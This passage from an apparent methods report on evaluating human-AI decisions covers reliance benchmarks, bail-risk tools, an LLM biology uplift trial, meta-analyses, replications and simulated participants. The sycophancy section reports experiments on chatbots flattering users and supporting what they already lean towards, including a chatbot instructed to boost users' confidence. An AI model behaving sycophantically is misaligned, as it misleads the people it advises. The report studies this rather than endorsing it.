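Guo and colleagues use such a benchmark to divide the loss into two parts. Their baseline is the score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the best score a rational person could achieve by choosing between the human and AI answers on each item, and the possible gain is the difference between the benchmark and the baseline. They then calculate the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did.

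- **Reliance loss**, from following the AI too often or too rarely, is the gap between the benchmark and this restricted score.
- **Discrimination loss**, from following it on the wrong items, is the gap between the restricted score and the participants' actual score.

Guo and colleagues divide both by the possible gain. In the invented 100-item example at the start of this report, the person and the AI disagreed on 40 items. Of those 40, the AI was right on 24, and the person followed it on 25.

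The split depends on what a rational person could have known. At one extreme, the information reveals who is right on every disputed item. More realistically, it might only sort these items into two groups of 20, with the AI right on 80% of one group and 40% of the other.

| | Every item is predictable | Two groups of items |
|---|---|---|
| Better of person and AI alone | 74 | 74 |
| Best possible score | 90 | 78 |
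| Best score when following the AI on 25 disputed items | 89 | 77 |
| Actual score | 77 | 77 |
| Reliance loss | 1/16 ≈ 6% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Discrimination loss | 12/16 = 75% | 0% |

Under the demanding benchmark, nearly all the loss comes from failing to tell the items apart. Under the realistic benchmark, the person told the items apart as well as anyone could and lost one point by following the AI on five too many. The decisions are the same in both columns, so researchers have to justify their benchmark before they can say what went wrong.

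Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, an admission test for US law schools. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied too much on the AI, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

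In the reanalysis, participants followed the AI more often than was best, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest designing explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, instead of trying to lower their trust in general. Their main analysis used the demanding kind of benchmark, which favours this conclusion. They report that a second analysis, which grouped similar items and checked the grouping by cross-validation, also supported the conclusion.

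The possible gain is useful to know by itself. Guo and colleagues found that in Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, the best possible combination of people and AI barely improved on the AI alone. No interface could have produced much complementarity in that experiment, so we can learn little about the interfaces it compared from a disappointing average.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

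All these calculations require the right answer for every item. In some real settings, the decision itself determines whether anyone learns that answer. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. This is called the selective labels problem, and collecting more cases does not solve it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A judge there either releases an arrested person without a deposit or demands cash bail. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a new offence, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have offended if released without a deposit. Researchers can count the first kind of error but not the second, because they never see what people given cash bail would have done without it.

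Random assignment makes a comparison possible anyway. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases alone and 1,000 with an AI's recommendation, with these invented results.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Released, no new offence | 550 | 530 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 340 |

Because cases were randomly assigned to get a recommendation, both groups contain about the same number of people, N, who would not offend if released. The judge alone released 550 of them, so N − 550 faced needless cash bail. With the AI, the figure is N − 530, which is 20 more whatever N is. The AI therefore prevented 20 harmful releases and caused 20 needless demands for bail. If both errors count equally, the AI did not change the total number of errors, although that total is unknown for either group.

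#### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

Comparing the judge with the AI alone is harder, because the AI never decided a case. Suppose it would have demanded bail from 250 people whom the judge alone released. Of these, 60 offended and 190 did not, so the AI would have made 130 more errors on them than the judge. Suppose it would also have released 50 people from whom the judge demanded bail. On those 50, the AI would have made anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the judge, if none would have offended if released, to 50 more, if all would have.

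The AI would thus have made 80 to 180 more errors per 1,000 cases, a difference of 8 to 18 percentage points. A larger sample, even one of a million cases, would make the two ends of this range more precise but would not bring them closer together. Researchers can sometimes narrow the range by using the other group, in which the judge may have released more people of the same kind. A confidence interval for a bounded quantity has to cover the whole range plus the sampling error at each end.

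#### What the bail experiment found

The experiment tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on age and criminal history that comes with a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which it was randomly decided whether the judge saw the assessment. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change the rate of either type of error.

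If the score had made the decisions alone, it would have led to substantially more needless demands for bail. The judge was clearly better overall only if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better. According to the paper's summary, replacing the judge with an algorithm gives worse classification. The evidence supports this for needless bail, but the comparison for all arrested people is inconclusive if the two errors count equally.

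Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an older language model, on the same information and again found more needless demands for bail. They describe all these results as an illustration of the method because the data cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. The method assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not change the judge's decisions in later cases. A judge who learned from the scores could violate the second assumption and make the two groups more alike.

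### From an estimate to a decision

The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos was too small to show whether language models give novices practical laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet only and 77 to use language models as well.

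The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four novices with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but this doesn't establish that AI made novices less likely to succeed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large fall and a large rise. Two more successes in the group with language models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

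Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without language models and 40% with them. Because few people finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measuring only completion also hides partial progress. The group with language models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because people who reach a late step have also passed the earlier ones. The core task people most often completed was growing cells, which 69% did with language models and 55% did without (p = 0.059).

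After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model to all five tasks together, which was not part of their original plan. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit is the same as the one for the core sequence, but here it applies to a single task. Several versions of the model gave similar overall estimates, but five tasks are few for estimating how much the effect varies between tasks.

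#### Applying a risk threshold

Suppose a regulator will require extra safeguards if a model raises novices' success on a typical task by more than a set factor. The regulator needs to know how probable it is that the true factor exceeds that threshold, which neither "not significant" nor "1.42 times" shows. The regulator can estimate this probability from the published interval if the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve.

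| Threshold | Probability that the true factor is higher |
|---|---|
| 1 (any increase) | 85% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1% |

The decision also depends on how bad each mistake is. If omitting necessary safeguards is ten times as bad as requiring unnecessary ones, the regulator should act when the probability exceeds 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%. With a threshold of 2, the probability is 13%, which is enough to act. If both mistakes are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%, so 13% is not enough.

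The regulator can infer that these models probably did not triple novices' success on a typical task under the trial's conditions. It cannot conclude that they had no effect, or that they increased success 1.42-fold, because the interval runs from a decrease to more than a doubling. A threshold for the number of people who could complete the whole sequence would need a separate calculation, with a baseline of 5 successes out of 76 (Wilson interval about 3% to 14%).

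The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks. Developers have since released much more capable models, and the interval does not account for that difference. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the AI, so more skilled users might have gained more. On the other hand, the models ran without their usual safety filters, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A regulator deciding about a 2026 model can use the trial as a starting point, but needs new data to rule out a large effect.

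## Do findings hold for other tasks, people and AI systems?

A regulator who applies Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial to a newer model has to assume that the trial's finding also holds for that model. A hospital makes a similar assumption when it relies on an experiment with different doctors or kinds of scan. Researchers can check such assumptions by comparing many finished experiments, running one experiment on many tasks, or repeating an old experiment with new participants.

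### The average of 106 experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the largest comparison of finished experiments. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored people alone, the AI alone and people with AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments with 370 measured effects.

The experiments measured different outcomes, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every effect to Hedges' g. Like Cohen's d, it expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations, but with a small correction for sample size. The last column of the table converts g to points, using the 16-point standard deviation from the logic experiment by He and colleagues.

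| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval | In points, if the standard deviation is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | +10 |
| People with AI against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −4 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (+0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.23), so there was no complementarity. Tests for publication bias suggested that experiments with a large gain over people alone were more likely to be published, so +0.64 is probably too high. The tests found no sign of this bias in the second comparison, but its baseline is the higher of two noisy scores, so −0.23 may exaggerate the loss.

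The average also combines very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Tasks in which participants chose between fixed options showed a loss (−0.27), while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that was not statistically significant (+0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

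#### What I-squared measures

Meta-analyses usually describe such differences with I², the share of the variation between measured effects that does not come from sampling error:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v).

τ² is the variance of the true effects and v is the typical sampling variance of one measured effect. Vaccaro and colleagues found an I² of 97.7% for complementarity, which makes τ² about 42 times as large as v. For augmentation it was 93.8%.

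I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the true effects differ, so a high I² does not by itself mean that the effects differ a lot. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.1. With 50 people per group, the sampling variance v is about 0.04 and I² is 20%. With 10,000 people per group, v is about 0.0002 and I² is 98%, although the true effects vary by the same amount.

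I² is also too high if v leaves out some of the sampling error, and Vaccaro and colleagues' v leaves out the error from sampling items. In the earlier example, sampling items added a standard error of 3.9 points to an experiment with 15 items, or 0.24 in units of g. Its square, 0.06, is more than the whole sampling variance for 50 people per group. The model has no term for this error, so differences caused by which items the researchers happened to pick appear as true differences between experiments.

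#### What to expect from the next experiment

A prediction interval is more useful than I² to someone planning a new study. The confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07 describes the average over experiments. The prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of one new, comparable experiment is expected to lie:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + standard error²).

The value of t here is 1.99. Vaccaro and colleagues report a test statistic of −2.89, so the standard error is 0.23/2.89 ≈ 0.08. An exact interval also requires τ from their model, but τ can be roughly estimated from the standard error. If the 106 experiments had about equal weight, the standard error is the spread between experiments divided by √106, so the spread is about 0.08 × √106 ≈ 0.8. Nearly all of that spread would be τ, since I² is so high. The table shows the interval for this value of τ and for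 two smaller ones, in case the estimate is too high.

| Assumed τ | 95% prediction interval | Share of new experiments with a true gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.66 to +0.20 | 14% |
| 0.4 | −1.04 to +0.58 | 29% |
| 0.8 | −1.83 to +1.37 | 39% |

Under all three assumptions, the interval includes both losses and gains. The average loss is fairly well established, but it's a poor predictor of whether a particular hospital or bank would have a loss. A hospital would learn more by finding out whether its doctors or the AI are better at the task.

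The same rough method gives a τ of about 0.55 for augmentation and a prediction interval from −0.5 to +1.7, so people would do worse with the AI than without it in about one new experiment in eight.

A "comparable" experiment means one like the 106. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzes the same data, reports that almost all of them let a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and that none took place in an ordinary workplace. A prediction interval based on these experiments therefore can't account for differences between a laboratory and a workplace such as a hospital ward.

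### Did feedback cause the better results?

Berger and colleagues think the average is too pessimistic because participants rarely had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had 30 items in one session and gave no outcome feedback, so participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback. Those conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effects, nearly all with feedback after every item.

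| Effects | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The evidence for the first difference is weak. Berger and colleagues give a Bayes factor of 2.36, meaning the data are 2.36 times as probable under models in which feedback matters as under models in which it doesn't. The evidence is much stronger for conditions with explanations, where the Bayes factor is 21. Without explanations, they found no evidence that feedback mattered. They infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. This is plausible, but the result for explanations with feedback comes from only 24 effects in four of the ten papers.

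None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so experiments with and without it also differed in other ways. One difference could be whether people or the AI were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues' figures for these two cases are +0.46 and −0.54. If people were better in a share p of the effects, the expected average is

0.46p − 0.54(1 − p) = p − 0.54.

Suppose people were better than the AI in 56% of the effects with feedback and 22% of those without. The average effects would then be +0.02 and −0.32, a difference of 0.34, even if feedback had no effect. These shares are hypothetical, but they also reproduce the overall average of −0.23.

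To test such explanations, Berger and colleagues took the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded and added them to the model one at a time. The effect of feedback kept the same direction in all 12 models, so any single recorded factor is less likely to explain the difference. Several factors together still could, and ten papers are too few to adjust for many at once. A factor that nobody recorded could also explain it, such as how easily people can learn the task from its answers.

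An analysis by Berger and colleagues gives some support to the proposed mechanism. In three data sets that recorded every decision in order, they found that participants learned to side with a better AI over time when the task gave them useful signals. But they call their main result correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. Such an experiment would use one task and one AI and randomly assign people to get feedback, explanations, both or neither. To test whether feedback matters more with explanations, researchers would need enough participants to detect an interaction, which usually takes many more than detecting the effect of feedback alone.

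### One experiment on 30 tasks

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes a comparison across tasks in its design. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and support what they already think. Many researchers expect it to polarise decisions by pushing people further in the direction they already favour.

Conlon and Schwardmann took 30 tasks from earlier work by Enke and colleagues (2025), leaving out only one that Enke's team had treated as a special case. The tasks include investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. Because Conlon and Schwardmann chose the whole set in advance, they could not pick tasks that favoured a particular result.

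In March 2026, 1,510 people each did ten of the tasks:

1. Participants read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving a stranger a little or a lot.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them, separately for each task, to decide without AI, to chat with an ordinary chatbot, or to chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes and used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
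3. Participants made their final choice.

Polarisation is the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot moved the two groups towards the middle by 0.11 and 0.10 standard deviations, reducing the gap by 0.22 (95% confidence interval about 0.15 to 0.28), even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted an increase in polarisation.

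The interval accounts only for variation between participants, so it applies to these 30 tasks. If the true effect varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, an interval for new tasks of the same kind would run from about 0.12 to 0.32, which still excludes zero. With only two or three tasks, the choice of tasks would have added much more uncertainty.

#### What the results for single tasks show

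Conlon and Schwardmann found a reduction in polarisation in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of these it was significant at the 10% level. These results are consistent with AI advice reducing polarisation in every task, even though the reduction was significant in only a third of them. Each task had about 170 people without AI and 170 with the ordinary chatbot, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.19. If the true reduction were 0.22 in every task, about 26 tasks would show a reduction and about 9 would be significant at that level.

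In one task, where participants stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, polarisation increased by roughly 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.054). This increase is significant at the 10% level that the researchers used for single tasks, but not at the usual 5%.

A team that studied only the coffee task would have found that people who leaned towards paying a lot and people who leaned towards paying little moved further apart after talking to a chatbot. The team could have shown from the transcripts that the chatbot flattered its users, and the result would have matched what most experts expected. A small change to the exclusion rules might have brought the p-value below 0.05. The paper would probably have concluded that sycophantic AI polarises consumers, and nothing in its data would have suggested that the average effect over 30 tasks is in the opposite direction.

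The coffee task could still be a true exception. If chatbots had no effect in any task, at least one of the 30 would show an increase this strong in about 56% of repetitions. If they reduced polarisation by 0.22 in every task, that would happen in only about 3% of repetitions. This is some evidence that the effect differs for coffee, but researchers would have to repeat the task with new people to find out, because they singled it out only for having the most extreme result of the 30.

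The tasks also limit the claim. Most are standard economics problems, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved. Less polarisation also does not necessarily mean better decisions. In tasks with a right answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, but the experiment did not compare people with the AI working alone, so it provides no evidence on complementarity.

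### Repeating an experiment with new people

In a direct replication, researchers repeat an experiment as closely as they can with new participants. This tests whether the original result was due to chance, tuning or something specific to the first sample.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reported that people who had just thought about God were more willing to accept recommendations from an AI. The paper included eight experiments and data on the use of automated financial advisers in 21 countries. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, mentions choices of films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners.

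An effect may not be general even when many experiments on different choices have found it. *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five online experiments, keeping closely to the original procedures, and found an effect that was not statistically different from zero. FORRT's online register of replications records the outcome as failed in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, and lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four experiments. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point if scores have a standard deviation of 16 points.

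Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and say they cannot identify why the published effects did not reappear. *Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024), the original researchers' response, names two moderators in its full title: whether participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Either could matter, but a moderator proposed after a failed replication is a new hypothesis, and the data that led to it are development data. Keeping only participants who followed an instruction to think about God would also repeat the problem of an exclusion rule that affects one condition more than the other.

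#### Twenty-six replications of online experiments

A single failure does not show how often published results fail. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) looked for every social-science experiment published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018 that used participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and met a few practical criteria. They found 41 they could repeat and picked one important, statistically significant result from each.

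The researchers then let 162 social scientists bet on which results would replicate, and repeated the 12 experiments with the highest predicted chances, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the rest.

To choose the sample sizes, they assumed that the true effect was two-thirds of the published one and aimed for 90% power. If the original estimate was z standard errors from zero, the new sample has to be larger by a factor of

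(3.24 / (⅔ × z))².

Holzmeister and colleagues never used fewer people in a replication than the original study had. Replicating a barely significant result (z = 2) requires 5.9 times as many people as the original, while a result with z = 4 requires 1.5 times as many. On average, the replications had 1,018 participants and the originals had 292.

| Group | Replicated |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted chances | 10 of 12 |
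| Lowest predicted chances | 4 of 12 |
| Random choice from the rest | 0 of 2 |
| All | 14 of 26 (54%, interval 33% to 73%) |

A replication counted as a success if it found a significant effect in the same direction. It could meet that standard with a much smaller effect than the original, so effect sizes matter too. The average effect in the replications was 45% of the original average, and even in the 14 successes it was about 70%. One would expect roughly this much exaggeration in the original studies if journals mainly publish significant results from small studies.

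The 54% covers only the 26 candidates that were repeated. Betting prices largely determined which ones were repeated, so the figure is not an estimate for all 41 candidates or for online experiments in general. Depending on how the other 15 would have turned out, the rate for the full set is between 34% and 71%.

The set also provides little evidence about AI advice. The candidates were general social-science experiments, such as studies of whether slow-motion video makes an action look intentional or whether inequality makes rich people less generous. One compared how people and machines learn, but it did not test whether an AI helps people decide. All 41 appeared before 2019, so none could have tested advice from a current language model. The figures are a reasonable warning about small online experiments in general, but 54% is not an estimate of the replication rate for human-AI decision-making.

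#### Partial successes

Some findings about human-AI decisions have held up when the same team tested them on new people. Agarwal and colleagues correctly predicted that a new group would do better at fact-checking with the AI's probability than without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues again found that people solved fewer problems after losing access to an AI. The gap was 35% of its original size, but they had changed the design, so this was not a direct replication.

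Both are better evidence than a single experiment. An independent team would provide a stronger test, because it would not share the first team's habits in recruiting people, building the interface and handling the data. But the AI may no longer be available by the time another team repeats the experiment, a problem that most psychology experiments don't have.

### When the AI changes

A newer AI can reverse a finding even if people behave exactly as before. In the earlier example with 100 yes/no items, the person accepted the AI's advice on 75% of the disputed items where the AI was right and rejected it on 56% of those where the AI was wrong.

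Now replace that AI, which scored 74, with one that scores 94. Suppose it is wrong on six items, and the person is right on four of these. The person and the AI are then both right on 62 items and both wrong on 2. They disagree on 36, of which the AI is right on 32. If the person accepts and rejects advice at the same rates as before, the final score is

62 + 0.75 × 32 + 0.56 × 4 ≈ 88.

| | Old AI | New AI |
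|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 66 | 66 |
| AI alone | 74 | 94 |
| Person with AI | 77 | 88 |
| Gain over the person alone | +11 | +22 |
| Gain over the better of the two | +3 | −6 |

The new AI doubles the augmentation and turns complementarity into a loss. The conclusion from the experiment with the old AI was correct for an adviser only slightly better than the person. This fits the pattern across the 106 experiments, where Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results differed significantly by type of AI and year of publication. Their search ended in June 2023, so their averages can't measure how people decide with models released since then.

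AI systems also change in ways other than accuracy. In the sycophancy experiment, the two chatbots used the same models and differed by one sentence in their instructions. The added sentence raised the share of supportive arguments from 62% to 77%, and the reduction in polarisation fell from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.03. A company could make a change of that size in an update without announcing a new model.

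#### Checking an old finding against a new model

Researchers can rerun part of an experiment without recruiting participants. The AI's score on the old items is the easiest part to rerun, although a newer model may have seen the items in training. Conlon and Schwardmann also measured sycophancy, which they thought was responsible for the effect in their experiment. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages, two for each task, to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the supportive and opposing arguments in the replies. All the models gave more supportive than opposing arguments, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend towards more sycophancy.

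This check is informative because the chatbot reduced polarisation less in tasks where its first reply was more sycophantic. It is therefore reasonable to expect a similar effect from another model with similar replies. This is still a prediction, since people talked to only two of the models. A new model might also differ in ways that the count of arguments doesn't measure, such as how convincing the arguments are.

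Agarwal and colleagues' prediction for a newer model has the same gap, because it assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old model's. If the response changes, researchers have to measure it again with people. A small sample can be enough to detect a large change. The new study should include the old AI where possible, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether a different result comes from the AI or from the new participants.

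### Five public data sets compared

There is direct evidence that people's behaviour changes when the quality of advice does. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) reanalysed five public data sets with 1,074 participants in total. In one data set, 100 people each made 30 decisions about chess moves with an AI's advice. For about half of these people, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last 10.

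In the ten decisions before the change, these participants chose the better move 70% of the time. This fell to 21% in the next five decisions and rose to 33% in the last five. Their first answers, given before seeing the advice, showed no comparable fall, so the loss came from the advice and not from harder positions. Participants had begun to adapt within ten decisions of the change, but their accuracy was still far below its earlier level. An experiment that ended five decisions after the change would have overestimated the lasting drop in accuracy, and one that averaged over all 30 decisions would have hidden most of the drop.

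Three of the other data sets allow the same comparison across tasks. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Liu selected the items on which the advice was wrong.

| Task | Participants | Right before wrong advice | Right after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51.2% | 34.0% | −17.2 points |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51.0% | 43.9% | −7.1 points |
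| Trip planning | 258 | 47.3% | 45.7% | −1.6 points |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in each task, but the loss in art was about ten times as large as in trip planning. The cause can't be identified because the tasks, participants and advice all differed. The dermatology participants were professionals averaging 15 years of experience, so expertise might have protected them, but so might the choice of images. Art and dermatology each had only five items with wrong advice, and Liu's intervals resample participants but leave the items fixed. If the loss varied between items with a standard deviation of 15 points, having only five items would add a standard error of 6.7 points to each task's estimated loss. The 10-point gap between art and dermatology could then easily be due to chance.

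Liu analysed each data set separately and did not test whether the results from some could predict the results from another. A reader can try this with the three changes in the table by using the average change in two tasks to predict the change in the third.

| Task to predict | Average of the other two | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | −4.4 points | −17.2 points | 12.9 points |
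| Dermatology | −9.4 points | −7.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Trip planning | −12.2 points | −1.6 points | 10.6 points |

All three predictions have the right direction, but two are off by more than 10 points. A 95% prediction interval for a fourth task runs from about −48 to +31 points. The interval is wide mainly because three tasks are too few to estimate how much tasks differ, which raises the multiplier t from about 2 to 4.3.

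The fifth data set comes from He and colleagues' logic experiment, in which a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately. Liu found no sign that the tutorial also helped people resist wrong advice. The estimated change was −1.4 points, with an interval from −8.9 to +6.0, so a modest benefit is still possible. But measuring how well people know their own ability can't replace measuring their decisions.

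Liu inspected all five data sets while developing the method, so none was held out. For that reason, Liu puts more weight on effect sizes and consistent patterns than on any single significance test. Before the new analyses, Liu checked the data against the original studies and reproduced several of their published results. This can reveal errors in the files or the code, but it reuses the same people's answers, so it can't show whether new participants would respond the same way. A test of transfer would fix the measure in advance, use these data to predict the loss in a task that nobody has analysed yet, and then collect the answers.

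## Can simulated participants replace held-out people?

Testing a finding on new people is slow and expensive, and researchers may have to repeat the test whenever the AI changes. Many therefore try simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to act in place of human participants. Typically they give the model a persona, which is a short description of a person, show it the material from one condition and ask for a decision. They can run a new condition hundreds of times at little cost. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulated participants do not tire of long questionnaires and can stand in for groups that are hard to recruit. The paper also distinguishes between using simulations to decide what to test on people and treating the simulated answers as evidence about people. These two uses need very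 different evidence.

### A narrow interval around the simulator's answer

Suppose that people follow an AI's wrong advice 40% of the time, and a simulator follows it 60% of the time. With 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the simulator's rate is about 57% to 63%. That interval is accurate for the simulator, but it is centered about 20 points above the human rate. Extra runs don't reduce this gap, and researchers can't measure it without human data.

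In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) measured this distance for reliance on AI. In the original experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look up the answer themselves. The questions came from five subjects, and the AI sounded certain, fairly confident or unsure. The table shows how often people and three small language models relied on the AI for college mathematics.

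| | AI sounds certain | AI sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 0% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 95% | 83% |

Each simulated figure comes from about 192 runs. If the runs were independent, the intervals in the first column would be 3–9% for Qwen and 91–97% for Phi. A researcher who used only one of these models would get a fairly precise answer, but it would depend largely on which model they chose. Phi is close to people in the first column, but only because it relied on the AI almost regardless of how certain the AI sounded. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) also reports that models can differ substantially in their simulated answers.

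Wang and Hu then tried larger models and read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

| | Average error in reliance | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, the best simulator | 22.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.9 points | 19.6 points |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | – | 4.6 points |
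| A second sample of 50 people (calculated) | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

Both simulators predicted differences between subjects less accurately than assuming there were none. Qwen2.5 72B still ranked the 15 combinations of subject and certainty much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but a rule that used only how certain the AI sounded would do better, at 0.94.

The comparison has limits. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. They also had to guess which question went with which wording, and they assumed that all decisions are independent when calculating their figures for a second human sample.

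### Simulated and real customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated people in conversations, using 115 tasks from a benchmark for AI agents in online retail, such as changing an order or returning a product. The agent was always GPT-4o, and only the language model playing the customer changed.

| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
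|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The largest gap is 8.9 points, although the agent was the same throughout. With three runs for each customer model, the gap's standard error is about 2.8 points, so its exact size is uncertain. But a developer who tested two agents, each with a different simulated customer, could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the agents.

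Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person did four of 18 tasks. The researchers had run each task five times with a simulated customer and chosen three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The two averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 31% of people. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with 39%.

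Regression to the mean probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks, because the researchers apparently used the same five runs to select the tasks and to score the simulated customers. Regression can't easily explain the gap on the 60% tasks. Simulated customers averaged 68% across all 115 tasks, so we would expect new runs on the 60% tasks to score slightly higher, not lower.

The next table compares groups aged 18 to 34. The calibration error is the average distance between the human and simulated success rates across the six levels.

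| Group | Success with real users | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not significant. The differences in calibration error are also hard to interpret, because each group supplied only about 27 conversations per difficulty level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an error of about 8 points. The evidence for a difference between the two US dialect groups is stronger. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers (p < 0.001), a gap that testing with a single generic simulated customer could not have revealed.

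Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than those with real people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, where the user was usually responsible. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore work mainly on the agent's errors and could miss failures caused by users' unclear or incomplete requests.

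### When the treatment changes the participant

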